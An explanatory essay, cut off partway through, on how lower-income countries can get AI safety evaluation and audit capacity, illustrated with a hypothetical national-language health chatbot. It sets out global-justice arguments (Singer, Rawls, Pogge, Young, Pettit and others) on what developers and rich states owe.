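# Global access to AI safety evaluation and audit capacity for lower-income countries

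## What AI evaluation and audit are, and who can carry them out

AI evaluation is the structured testing of an AI model or system to find out what it can do, how often it fails and how it behaves. An AI audit is a more formal exercise: someone independent examines a specific system against stated criteria and documents the findings. Companies, universities and public bodies do this work, and most of the expertise for it sits in the few countries where developers build the leading models. Governments elsewhere buy or permit services that run on those models, often with no practical means of checking them. Much of the policy debate about this gap concerns lower-income countries, meaning those that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income. (Many writers speak of the "Global South" instead, a looser term that takes in richer countries as well.)

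### The terms, applied to a health chatbot

Suppose the health ministry of a lower-income country offers the public a chatbot that answers medical questions by text message. A local firm built it on a large language model from a foreign frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). The frontier developer is the provider of the model, the local firm is the provider of the chatbot, and the ministry, which puts the chatbot to use, is the deployer. The case is invented but plausible. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes health workers in Rwanda who use an AI application for clinical support, with translation to and from Kinyarwanda. It also reports that about one in four chatbot conversations touch on health or wellness.

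To evaluate the chatbot, the firm might collect 500 questions like those patients really send, put them to the system and have nurses grade the replies. The firm could then calculate what share of replies were correct, what share were harmful, and how often the chatbot failed to send someone with chest pain to a clinic. The test has to cover the whole chatbot. The United Nations panel states as a general rule that the unit of evaluation is the deployed system with its tools, environment and users. The frontier developer may have tested its model thoroughly on English medical questions, but the ministry's patients reach that model through a translation step and a set of instructions written by the local firm. Either can introduce errors. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

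A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand questions from a medical licensing exam. Anyone can use it to compare two models, or this year's version of a model with last year's. Benchmarks are cheap to run, but their scores are easy to misread. If the answers were in the model's training data, a high score measures memory. The United Nations panel reports that evaluators increasingly keep their test sets private to avoid this. Leading models also score almost perfectly on so many benchmarks that the scores often can't separate a good model from a better one. For the ministry, a few hundred unpublished questions from its own clinics would probably be more useful than a famous benchmark in English.

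In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the failures. A red team for the chatbot might pose as a teenager asking about overdoses, or insist that a herbal remedy cures malaria and see whether the chatbot starts to agree. The resulting list of weaknesses does not show how often ordinary patients will encounter them, because the testers were deliberately looking for failures. A short list may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas.

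An audit covers more than the chatbot's replies. The auditor works from existing criteria, such as the data protection law, the clinical guidelines and the ministry's contract with the firm, then examines test records and complaint logs and checks who in the ministry is supposed to read the error reports. An evaluation alone is not an audit, though an audit can include one if the auditors run their own tests.

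It also matters who employs the auditor. Second-party audits are conducted by outsiders under contract with the developer, the deployer or a funder, and third-party audits by outsiders with no such contract. If the ministry hires a consultancy, or the foundation that paid for the chatbot does, the audit is second-party, however honest the consultants are. A university team with its own money could do a third-party audit, and so could a data protection authority acting under statute. A contract tends to give auditors more access to records and staff but less freedom over what to examine and publish. A ministry with no legal power over the developer may well learn more from a second-party audit with good access than from a third-party audit without it.

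Assurance is the broadest of these terms. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Partnership on AI's policy brief on developing economies, defines it as assessing how far an AI system deserves trust and communicating the result. Its techniques include evaluation, auditing and certification. Partnership on AI reports that trust in AI across the Global South ranges from over-reliance to scepticism. An audit whose results are never shared cannot help the nurse who ignores a good tool or the patient who believes a bad one. Partnership on AI also argues that the field developed mainly in advanced economies and has left many risks in developing countries unaddressed.

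### Four things a country may lack

Say that nobody in the country has checked the chatbot. The country may lack access to the model, tools to test it, people able to use the tools, or authority to act on the result, and a remedy for one of these can be useless against another. (The United Nations panel divides capacity differently, into infrastructure, talent, and governance and public services, which suits its wider interest in building AI as well as checking it.)

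Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. Black-box access means they can only send inputs and see outputs. The ministry already has roughly this much as a user of the chatbot. It could find out whether the chatbot gives bad advice on snakebite, but rarely why. Deeper access can include the model's internals, its training records, versions without safeguards, or the developer's staff. With it, a tester could learn whether the training data included any medical text in the national language. Some methods require deeper access. For example, researchers have trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model is being honest, but outsiders can apply these to a closed model only if its developer gives them access to the activations.

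Developers decide how much of this access to grant. According to the United Nations panel, the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although some laws compel disclosure. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that 81 of 102 notable models from 2025 were released without their training code.

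An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. If the local firm had built on one, testers could examine its internal workings, patients' messages could stay in the country, and the developer could not revoke access. But the download does not include the training records, and anyone else who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

The tools are mostly ordinary: question sets, reference answers from local clinicians, software to run the tests, and computers, which become a significant expense if the country wants to run a large open-weight model itself. These tools are in short supply for low-resource languages, which have little machine-readable text or speech for training and testing AI. The United Nations panel counts more than 7,000 living languages and finds that evaluation infrastructure reflects only a small fraction of them,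 while models produce unsafe replies more readily in low-resource languages than in English. Newer tests, in which an AI agent carries out a task in a simulated environment, also cost more to build than question sets.

The chatbot needs testers who know medicine, the language and some statistics. The need for statistics is easy to underrate. If one version of the chatbot answers 94 per cent of 200 questions correctly and another answers 96 per cent, the difference is four questions, which could easily be due to chance. That result gives a ministry almost no basis for choosing a supplier.

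Authority means the power to demand records, delay a launch, order a correction or take the chatbot offline. The ministry has some authority over the local firm through its contract, but almost none over the developer abroad. The United Nations panel, using figures from the UN's trade and development body, counts 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports particular momentum for such strategies among lower-income economies, but a strategy gives no official the right to inspect anything. An AI safety institute, a public body that evaluates advanced models and advises its government, doesn't by itself provide that right either, and its findings have no effect until someone with legal power acts on them.

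A regulator that has authority but few testers can base its own decision on another authority's tests or reviews. This is called reliance, and medicines regulators in small countries do it routinely. For the chatbot, reliance would work only to the extent that the foreign tests resembled local use, and tests of the bare model in English would not resemble it much. The alternative is capacity-building, which in the strict sense means help that leaves the recipient able to do the work itself. A donor does not achieve this by paying for model access in a ministry with no testers, or by training twenty testers and leaving them without a model to test or a regulator to report to.

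### Where the capacity lies

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel's 40 members are scientists and experts from every region who serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, the week before a meeting of governments in Geneva. It does not represent the views of the United Nations and leaves out military uses of AI. It reflects a broad consensus, but members do not have to endorse every point. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

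The panel mentions measures that may help, including national and regional AI safety institutes and a Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed, but it does not prescribe policy. It does not settle what richer states or companies owe, including who must pay for these measures or who must open their models to inspection.

What it does offer is a picture of concentration, of which these are the main figures:

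| | Notable AI models, 2025 | Share of AI supercomputer performance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 75% |
| China | 35 | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 13 | 10% |

The model counts come from Stanford HAI, which uses a list that the research institute Epoch AI compiles by hand. Epoch AI picks models for technical advance, historical significance or high citation rates, so the list does not cover every model, and "notable" is broader than "frontier". A model whose makers come from two countries can count for both. An earlier edition of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), used data from February 2026 and counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. With the April data, the counts rose to 59 and 35. The ranking stayed the same, but the exact numbers are not reliable.

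The 13 match eight models from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom, all high-income economies. Lower-income countries do build models (the panel mentions open-weight projects in India), but none appears in this count. Ownership is also concentrated. Companies produced over 90 per cent of the notable models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba helped produce 45 of the 102.

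The panel relied on public data about computing power compiled by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers about 500 systems up to March 2025, an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, though the researchers think the split between countries is broadly representative. They add that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many of these systems are open to remote customers through cloud services. Ownership is the better guide to control. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

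Neither column of the table counts evaluators, so the figures are only limited evidence of a country's capacity to evaluate AI. Testing a chatbot takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train its model, and a country with no supercomputer could do it competently. The figures are relevant to evaluation mainly because they show which places and which few companies an outside tester needs permission from to get access.

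The United Nations panel judges that computing infrastructure, evaluation expertise and data are concentrated where AI is built, and that most member states therefore depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt" to local conditions. It gives no count of these states. Dickinson's *AI explained*, a summary for UN News, narrows the finding to developing countries, which leaves out the panel's important point, made in the same passage, that many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel adds that most governments in advanced economies do not have the technical staff to keep up with the technology.

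A few states and companies can examine the most capable models, and nearly everyone else, perhaps including France and Canada, depends on them to some degree. The divide is therefore not simply between rich and poor countries. Wealth still helps, because a rich government that wants evaluators can usually hire some, and its language is more likely to have test sets already. Frontier developers also lack local knowledge. They are unlikely to know how a mother in a rural district describes a feverish child by text message, or how a fraudster in East Africa would use AI against mobile money customers, and tests of those risks are of little use without people who do.

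The panel acknowledges that the evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. This hardly affects the counts of models and machines, but it matters a great deal for the ministry's decision, because studies of whether such a chatbot helps or harms patients will mostly describe patients in other health systems. The country may be unable to do the local testing that could fill the gap.

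If a few companies and governments have the means to check AI systems that most of the world now depends on, what should they provide to the rest? Is providing it charity, a debt of justice, or solidarity, meaning mutual support among parties who share a risk or a cause? And what must a country without those means be able to do for itself, whatever help it receives?

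## Is access owed? Arguments from global justice and solidarity

Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what people in rich countries owe to people in poor ones. Few of them had AI in mind, but most of their arguments apply to it with little change. The arguments start from different facts: that someone is in danger, that someone else helped cause the danger, that the two trade with each other, or that one has power over the other. The starting point determines who has to act, what they have to provide and when they may stop.

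The health ministry's chatbot is again a useful example. A frontier developer in a rich country sells access to its model, and a lower-income state uses the model to give health advice. In this hypothetical case, two of every 100 replies in English are harmful, compared with eight of every 100 in the national language. The developer has never tested the model in that language and the ministry has no means to, so neither knows about the gap, and nobody acted with malice. The figures are invented, but the direction of the gap matches what the UN's scientific panel found about low-resource languages.

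The ministry could use four kinds of help: test results, testing tools, deeper access to the model, and lasting capacity. Lasting capacity means trained staff with a budget, and a regulator who can act on their findings. It would also let the country catch later failures.

### Help for people in need

The best-known argument needs no history between the parties at all. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote it while nine million people were refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. His argument runs:

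1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent much of this suffering at a far smaller cost to themselves.
4. So they ought to prevent it, and they do wrong if they don't.

Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. Singer holds that it makes no moral difference how far away the child is or how many other people could help. He also gives a weaker version of his principle, which requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even this version would make much of what people call charity a duty.

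On this argument, the duty to the ministry's patients falls on anyone who can help at little sacrifice, regardless of who contributed to the problem. That includes the developer, its government, a foundation and a well-funded university. The developer might offer to pay its share once its competitors pay theirs. Singer considered the same reply about famine relief, that if everyone gave £5 the refugees would have enough, so nobody has to give more than £5. He answered that this conclusion holds only if everyone actually gives £5.

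In a later postscript, Singer adds that his argument covers development assistance as well as famine relief, and that aid should take whatever form is most effective. For the chatbot, the most effective help is probably a test in the national language followed by a correction or a warning. Singer's principle supports building lasting capacity only if that would prevent more harm for the same money. He also does not think anyone has to give aid that is unlikely to work, which would exclude deeper model access for a ministry with no testers. The duty ends when further help would require a sacrifice comparable to the harm it prevents, or when others have already met the need.

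Singer concedes that we may be better placed to judge what people near us need, but he thought relief organisations had solved this by stationing expert observers in famine areas. That answer is weaker for AI testing, because the experts who can judge a chatbot's reply in the national language about a feverish child are mostly local nurses and doctors, few of whom have time for this work. So his principle gives more support to paying local testers than it first seems to.

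Critics often object that Singer asks too much. The strong version of his principle would require people to give until giving more would hurt them or their dependants as much as it helped others, and he accepts this. The philosopher John Arthur argued that we may give our own interests extra weight simply because they are ours. Singer replied that such a permission is at best a useful rule for running a society, and that extreme suffering overrides it. The objection is weak when a developer could test one more language for a tiny part of its revenue, but it grows stronger as advocates ask for testing in every language and every public service, which raises the total cost.

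In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argues that "well-ordered" peoples have a limited duty to help "burdened" societies build just or decent institutions. Well-ordered peoples, whether liberal or not, respect human rights and give their members a real part in political decisions. Burdened societies lack the political traditions, the know-how and often the resources to become well-ordered. Rawls reasons that a people needs just or decent institutions to direct its own life, that burdened societies cannot easily build these alone, and that well-ordered peoples can help. The duty ends once the institutions are in place, even if the society is still poor.

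Rawls defended the cut-off with an example. Two societies start with equal wealth. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Both chose freely, so Rawls saw no reason to tax the richer one to benefit the other.

For the health ministry, Rawls's duty of assistance would fall on the developer's home state and other well-ordered states, not directly on the developer. The duty calls for lasting capacity, since a test report from abroad does not help a country manage its own affairs. Rawls also warned that money alone rarely fixes institutions and that helpers must not act paternalistically. It is debatable where the duty's cut-off lies for AI. A state can be decent without chatbots, but once it runs part of its health service on a model, its government has lost some control of its own affairs if it cannot find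 out whether the service injures people. The cut-off then plausibly moves to include the ability to find out.

But many lower-income countries have elections, courts and a working civil service, so they may already count as well-ordered. If they do, Rawls's duty of assistance gives them nothing, even though their chatbots fail just as often. They would have to appeal instead to the standards of fair trade that Rawls expected peoples to agree on. Tasioulas, in *Global justice without end?*, keeps the cut-off but sets it higher, because he thinks Rawls's target is too easy to reach. The doctoral thesis *Duties to Burdened Societies* goes further, arguing that even someone who accepts that we owe much less to foreigners than to fellow citizens should find the duty more demanding than its defenders assume.

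### Harm, and taking part in it

Most people think it worse to push a child into a pond than to walk past one. Thomas Pogge, in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), used this intuition to argue that rich countries are doing something closer to pushing:

1. Everyone has a duty not to harm others, and it is stricter than the duty to help them.
2. Those who impose an institutional order harm its subjects if the order foreseeably and avoidably leaves their human rights unfulfilled.
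3. Rich states, with the support of their citizens, impose such an order through the rules of trade, lending and property.
4. So they must reform those rules and make up for the harm.

Even without a theory of global justice, the ordinary duty not to harm implies that the developer, whose chatbot injures some of its users, should have tested it in the language or told the ministry that it had not. Pogge's argument extends responsibility to the states that write the rules governing such companies. Trade secret law lets companies withhold test records, and some trade agreements, including the trans-Pacific pact CPTPP, limit governments' power to demand source code as a condition of sale. If rules like these prevent the ministry from learning that its patients are being harmed, and other workable rules would not, then the states that wrote them share responsibility for the harm. They would owe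 changes to the rules, access to test results and to the model where the rules now block it, and compensation. Their duty would end once the rules no longer caused avoidable harm and the victims had received redress.

*Poverty, negative duties and the global institutional order* (2008) objects that Pogge does not separate the harm that global institutions do from the harm that particular states do through domestic policy. The objection applies here because the ministry could have asked for evidence in its own language before it signed, as a careful ministry would have. But if trade rules made the evidence unobtainable, the states that made those rules share responsibility for the harm, even though the ministry was careless. If the developer would have handed over its results on request, Pogge's argument is much weaker in this case, and the blame lies mainly with the ministry.

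Whether the chatbot harms patients also depends on what it is compared with. Many patients had nobody to ask before it arrived, and advice that is harmful eight times in 100 may be better than none. But Pogge compares harm with a feasible alternative rather than with the past, and a tested chatbot is feasible and not especially expensive. This argument assumes that the developer would stay in the market. If a duty to test in every language drove developers out of small countries, the feasible alternative would be no chatbot, and it would be much harder to say that anyone had harmed the patients on balance.

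Pogge's argument requires someone to be at fault. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, used sweatshops to examine cases where fault is hard to assign. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the order to an exporter in the Philippines, which hired a contractor, which divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners who beat or cheat workers are guilty in the usual sense, and Young wanted the law to punish them. But punishing them does little to relieve the price pressure at every link of the supply chain, and when one factory closes, another opens.

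Young calls this structural injustice, which exists when many people, mostly following accepted rules, together put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or plenty. Her second premise is that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process bears some responsibility for it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular act. She concludes that they must all work to change the process.

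The chain behind the chatbot is similar but shorter, running from the developer through a cloud company and a local software firm to the ministry, and a foreign foundation may be paying. Each can blame the next. They all treat it as normal to sell a model wherever there are customers while testing it mainly in English, a practice that Young's argument calls into question. On her view they share responsibility for the gap, those with more power to influence the process bear more of it, and none can discharge it alone. One developer's extra test would help this ministry but leave the practice unchanged. They therefore owe joint reform, such as a condition in every health contract that someone has tested the system in the language of its users, and they remain responsible until the process stops producing the injustice.

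The victims share responsibility too. Young observes that workers know things about their factories that no one else does, and cites research finding that company-sponsored inspections often fail or even do harm when they leave workers out. Testers who never ask nurses and patients what went wrong would probably repeat the mistake.

According to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), this responsibility is political rather than moral or legal, and shoppers who buy the clothes do nothing morally wrong. That makes it easier to raise with a company, since people who are accused usually look for someone else to blame, but it also makes the responsibility hard to enforce. Young admits that she has not worked out how much each participant must do, so an official could use her argument to tell the developer that they share the problem, but not how to divide the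 work.

### Fair terms and freedom from dependence

Rawls held that economic inequalities within a country are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst off, because citizens cooperate to produce the wealth and each can demand fair terms. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz used this reasoning to challenge Rawls's own view of international justice. He argued that trade and investment now amount to cooperation on a world scale, so if cooperation makes fair terms obligatory, the same principle must apply across borders.

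The ministry's country takes part in the AI economy. It pays fees, its patients' messages may help the developer improve the model if the contract allows that, and some of its workers may label training data. On Beitz's argument, the developer, its home state and everyone else who gains from the scheme must offer the country fair terms, and a product that is four times as harmful to one group of paying customers as to another looks unfair. Under this duty, they must first provide test results as good as those that English-speaking customers get, and the tools to produce them. The duty lasts as long as the cooperation does.

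Rawls objected that a principle without a cut-off would keep taxing a society that chose to save in order to benefit one that did not. But he allowed that an egalitarian principle could have its own target, beyond which transfers would stop, and that it might then differ little in practice from his duty of assistance. Applied to testing, Beitz's principle permits unequal capacity if the inequality serves the worst off, which many advocates of local capacity won't like. If three well-equipped institutes in rich countries could test in 200 languages more reliably than 80 small ones could, and gave the results to everyone, the principle would favour the three.

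A country that hardly uses AI and contributes nothing to it has little claim under the argument from cooperation. Beitz later appealed instead to the equal moral standing of all persons. That gives such a country a claim, but it also means the developer owes its customers nothing beyond what it owes everyone.

Republican philosophers (the name refers to a tradition of thought about freedom, not to a party) would not be satisfied with the three institutes. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave does as he likes, yet he is unfree, because he does it only by the master's leave. The argument for the ministry goes like this:

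1. A people is unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in its choices at will, whether or not they ever do so.
2. A state that depends on a model it can neither check nor easily replace gives the developer such power over part of its health service.
3. Those who hold unchecked power over others, and those who could restrain it, must bring it under the control of the people subject to it.
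4. So the developer and the states able to regulate it must give the country the means to check the model and act on what it finds.

If the developer discovered the language gap, corrected it at once and sent the ministry excellent test results every month, its duty would be largely done under most of the other arguments. Under the republican argument, the ministry would still depend on the developer's goodwill, since next year's management could drop the language, change the model without notice or stop the reports. The country therefore needs more than test results. It needs model access as a right, people able to use it, and the practical ability to switch suppliers or do without. The duty ends when the country has these, and resumes if it loses them.

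Pettit has also argued that corporations and international bodies can dominate states, and that weaker states should band together for protection. In "Republicanism and Global Justice" (2010), Cécile Laborde extends this concern to the background rules of the world economy, which can leave poor states exposed to domination even when no single power sets out to control them.

A developer has little power to dominate a ministry that can cancel its contract and either switch to another good supplier or run an open-weight model on its own machines. But a ministry that cannot check any of the models gains little from being able to choose among them. A harder problem for republicans is that aid also creates dependence. If a foreign foundation pays the testers' salaries one year at a time, the country has only moved part of its dependence from the developer to the foundation. France and Canada may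 also be unable to check frontier models, so the argument singles out lower-income countries only to the extent that they have fewer alternatives.

### Solidarity

Philosophers use "solidarity" more specifically than people who, as often happens, use it as a warmer word for aid. Sally Scholz, in *Political Solidarity* (2008), distinguishes three uses: the cohesion of a group, a society's protection of its vulnerable members, and the unity of people who commit themselves to a struggle against injustice. According to Andrea Sangiovanni's "Solidarity as Joint Action" (2015), people act in solidarity, roughly, when they share the goal of overcoming some serious adversity, each intend to do their part, do not bypass one another's wills, and are ready to share one another's fate in matters relevant to the goal.

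Solidarity differs from charity in that the partners share one another's fates. A foundation that gives the ministry a finished question set is generous, but it runs no risk itself and gives the ministry no say in the questions. Suppose instead that the ministry, its counterpart in a neighbouring state with the same language, and a public evaluation body in a rich country agree to test health chatbots together and decide jointly what to test. The two ministries supply nurses and real questions, and the rich country supplies engineers and computing. When the nurses find that a model gives dangerous advice about malaria drugs, the rich country stops using it in its own travel clinics until someone understands the fault. This arrangement is solidarity in Sangiovanni's sense, and the suspension is a fair test of that because the richer partner accepts a burden it could have avoided.

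The argument from solidarity is that partners in a common effort against a shared adversity owe it to each other to do their part, and that these states have entered into such an effort and so have this duty. The duty is to share tools and results among all partners and to ensure that each has the lasting capacity it needs to take part as an equal. It ends when the partners have overcome the adversity or ended the effort honourably. The developer is probably not a partner, since the others are checking its product and it gains from the sale either way.

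The second premise is weak. If solidarity binds only those who have joined, a rich state can avoid every duty by staying out. Miguel Luengo-Oroz, then a data scientist at the United Nations, tried to extend the idea in "Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI" (2019). He proposed that AI's makers and users should share the prosperity it creates and the burdens it imposes, and should consider its long-term effects before deploying it, so that no group is left behind. This is an attractive ideal, but it does not explain why a state that has not joined must share.

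On Scholz's account, which suggests a better reply, political solidarity is a response to injustice, so one of the other arguments must first show what the injustice is. Solidarity then governs how help is given. Those who suffer the injustice take part in deciding what to do, and privileged allies do not run the campaign on their behalf. On this view, solidarity mainly helps to determine what kind of help would be appropriate, and adds little to the question of whether a rich state owes anything.

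### How the arguments differ in practice

| Ground of the duty | Who owes it | What it mainly calls for in the health-advice case | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Anyone who can help at modest cost | Whatever prevents most harm, probably a test and a correction | When more help would cost as much as it saves, or others have met the need |
| Assistance with a cut-off | Well-ordered states | Lasting capacity | When the country can manage its own affairs |
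| Harm | The seller, and states that impose harmful rules | Test results, access that the rules now block, compensation | When avoidable harm stops and victims have redress |
| Shared processes | Everyone in the chain, more from the more powerful | Joint reform of how companies sell and test models | When the process stops producing injustice |
| Fair cooperation | All who gain from the scheme | Test results and tools on equal terms | Not while cooperation lasts |
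| Freedom from domination | The developer and states able to restrain it | Model access by right, and lasting capacity | When the country can check, contest and leave |
| Solidarity | Partners in the common effort | Shared tools and results, and capacity to take part as an equal | When the partners have overcome the adversity |

Providing test results has the broadest support and costs the least. The arguments from need, harm, shared processes, fair cooperation and domination all give the developer reason to find out how its model performs in the language and to tell the ministry. Fewer arguments support building lasting capacity. Someone asking a donor for ten years of testers' salaries should appeal to Rawls, to freedom from domination or to an existing partnership, because a donor moved only by need could reasonably reply that a good test report would prevent the same injuries for less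 money.

### Do duties of justice stop at the border?

In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that full duties of justice hold only among people under a common sovereign. A state coerces its citizens and acts in their name, so it must justify to them the inequalities that its laws produce. No authority does this to the whole world. On his view, we owe foreigners only a humanitarian minimum. We must relieve extreme need, respect basic rights and keep our agreements, but we need not justify the fact that foreigners have less.

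If Nagel is right, Beitz's argument fails, and so does much of Young's. The arguments from need and harm still hold, because both fall within the minimum owed to everyone. Outsiders may have to help the ministry reduce the eight harmful replies in 100 if those replies are killing people. On this view, once the replies no longer threaten anyone's life or basic rights, outsiders have no duty to help get the figure down to two.

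Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied in "Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?" (2006) that Nagel leaves out the middle ground between humanitarian relief and full equality. They argue that a body that makes rules with serious consequences for people must at least take their interests into account, even if it is not their sovereign. Young objects more fundamentally that views like Nagel's get the order backwards. In her view, people first depend on each other, then find that they need fair terms, and then build political institutions to secure them. On this account, the connection between the developer and the patients creates the obligation, and the lack of a common government only makes it harder to fulfil.

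Cohen and Sabel's middle position seems the safest for an official to rely on. It requires those who set the rules for AI testing to consider the people who will use the systems in other languages, though it does not require equal error rates everywhere. Many countries are absent from the main governance discussions, which suggests that the rule-makers often do not consider these people.

David Miller, like Nagel, limits the scope of justice, but he bases the limit on nationality. In Young's summary of his earlier work, Miller holds that people have duties to distribute goods according to need, desert and equal respect only to those who share their nation state and constitution. He saw that globalisation was weakening such states and concluded that social justice might be obsolete. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he added that nations are responsible for their own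 choices. On this view, if a government spends its money on a stadium rather than on AI testers, outsiders are not obliged to make up the shortfall.

Young answers that national borders arose largely through power and accident, so they are a poor basis for deciding whom justice protects. People also cooperate closely across borders and rightly expect fair terms when they do. National responsibility presupposes a real choice. A government that never learned about the error rate did not choose to accept it, and patients under an unelected government had even less choice. Miller himself accepts that everyone has a claim to a global minimum of basic human rights, whatever their government has done. His argument is strongest against a state that had both the money and a clear warning, but the ministry had no warning.

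### Did the ministry consent?

The developer may say that the ministry read the terms, compared suppliers and signed freely, and that a competent buyer takes the product as it is.

Consent transfers responsibility only if the buyer knows roughly what it is consenting to. The ministry did not know the error rate in the national language, which testing would have revealed, so the developer cannot use the purchase as proof that the ministry did not need testing. The patients, who bear the risk, mostly never saw the contract. The developer's own ignorance does not automatically excuse it either. On the conventional view of liability that Young describes, ignorance lessens responsibility when it is excusable, and it is hard to excuse a company for knowing nothing about a language in which it sells medical advice.

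The objection would be much stronger if the developer had stated plainly that it had not tested the model in this language and advised against medical use, and the ministry had gone ahead anyway. Most of the responsibility for the harm would then fall on the ministry, and the developer would owe far less under Pogge's argument. Singer's argument would hardly change, because the patients would be in just as much danger. The republican argument would hardly change either, because someone who agrees to depend on another's will still depends on it. But a developer that gives an honest warning has done a large part of what it owes, and people debating capacity rarely give credit for that.

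### Would clinics or schools be a better use of the money?

One objection is that a country with too few nurses should not spend scarce aid on AI evaluators. Singer's argument that aid should go wherever it does the most good strengthens this objection.

Whether the ministry should pay for testing depends on how often harmful replies cause injuries and what else the money could buy. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chatbot gives 100,000 replies a year in the national language, and that 8 per cent of them are harmful rather than 2 per cent. That is 6,000 more harmful replies, and if one in 100 of these leads to a serious injury, the gap causes 60 injuries a year. A test and correction that closed the gap for $60,000 would prevent them at $1,000 each in the first year. If a clinic can prevent a serious injury for $500, the money should go to the clinic. The case for the clinic is much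 stronger if only one harmful reply in 1,000 leads to injury, because testing then costs $10,000 per injury prevented. Testing is the better use of the money if no such clinic is available or if one harmful reply in 20 leads to injury. The ministry doesn't know which of these cases applies, which is a reason to pay for a small test before a large one. It could also switch the chatbot off in that language, with almost no loss if patients can get help elsewhere.

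The objection also assumes that all the help comes out of one budget. The developer's spending on tests would not otherwise have gone to nurses, and sending the ministry the results it already has costs the developer almost nothing. A developer that makes the model safer before selling it saves every buyer some of the expense.

Whether money would do more good elsewhere matters less when a duty arises from harm or unfair dealing. A factory that pollutes a village's well has to clean it up and cannot build a school instead, however much the village needs one. Similarly, a developer whose product injures patients owes them a remedy, although a foundation may still have better uses for its next grant.

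The objection that aid money is better spent on clinics than on AI evaluation therefore succeeds in some cases. A foundation that has wronged nobody and wants to do the most good should often fund the clinic, particularly in countries where few public services use AI. It should be more hesitant if it paid for the medical chatbot that needs evaluating, since a funder that pays for a medical service but not its safety checks has probably underestimated what the service costs.

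### Why self-interest reaches fewer countries

Supporters of capacity-building often avoid the moral arguments and tell rich governments that helping is in their own interest. They argue that unchecked AI failures in one country can spread to others, that local testers would catch some of them earlier or more cheaply, and that the help costs less than the damage it prevents. If they are right, rich states and developers should pay for it out of self-interest, whether or not justice requires it.

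For some failures, self-interest is a good argument for supporting AI safety evaluation in lower-income countries. A fraud scheme that uses AI against mobile money customers in one country may reach banks in another within weeks. A flaw that testers find in one language may exist in all languages. A developer also has a commercial reason to learn why its product fails in a large market before its customers leave.

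But each premise excludes some countries. The health chatbot's errors harm patients who speak the national language. If that language has three million speakers in one poor, remote country, the harm mostly stays there and rich states lose almost nothing. Such languages can still matter to rich states, because anyone in the world could translate a dangerous request into a language where the model's safeguards are weak. But the developer can look for that weakness at home with a few translators, and fix it without telling the ministry or improving the chatbot's answers about malaria. The countries that remain have big markets, widely spoken languages, or a role in cross-border crime or disease, and they are not in general the countries with the greatest need.

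Self-interest also affects what kind of help donors give. A donor who wants early warnings needs testers who report to the donor, but has no particular reason to give those testers the authority to suspend a system in their own country. Once the donor has what it needs or finds a cheaper source of warnings, it no longer has a reason to pay. The justice arguments cover injured patients even when their injuries cost people abroad nothing.

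Still, motives can change. Rawls expected peoples to cooperate at first out of self-interest and, after long experience of cooperating, to come to care about one another and accept sacrifices for each other. A testing partnership that began as an early-warning system might develop the same way, provided the poorer partners had a real share in running it from the start.

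## What states and companies have already promised

An official who asks a foreign government or company for help with testing has a stronger case if that government or company has already promised it in writing. How binding the promise is depends on the type of document and its wording. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once enough of them have done so for it to enter into force. Most General Assembly resolutions, including those on AI, are recommendations, even when every member state supports them. Summit declarations and most company pledges are political promises, and a state or company that breaks one loses some reputation but usually faces no other penalty. Even under a treaty, a party has a duty to do what the text states it "shall" do, but not what the text merely "encourages" it to do.

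### The Covenant on economic and social rights

The strongest relevant text is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. It entered into force in 1976 and now has more than 170 parties. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. Under article 2(1), each party undertakes to take steps towards the Covenant's rights "individually and through international assistance and co-operation, especially economic and technical", to the maximum of its available resources. Neither article mentions evaluation or audit, so anyone who claims a duty to help with them has to infer it.

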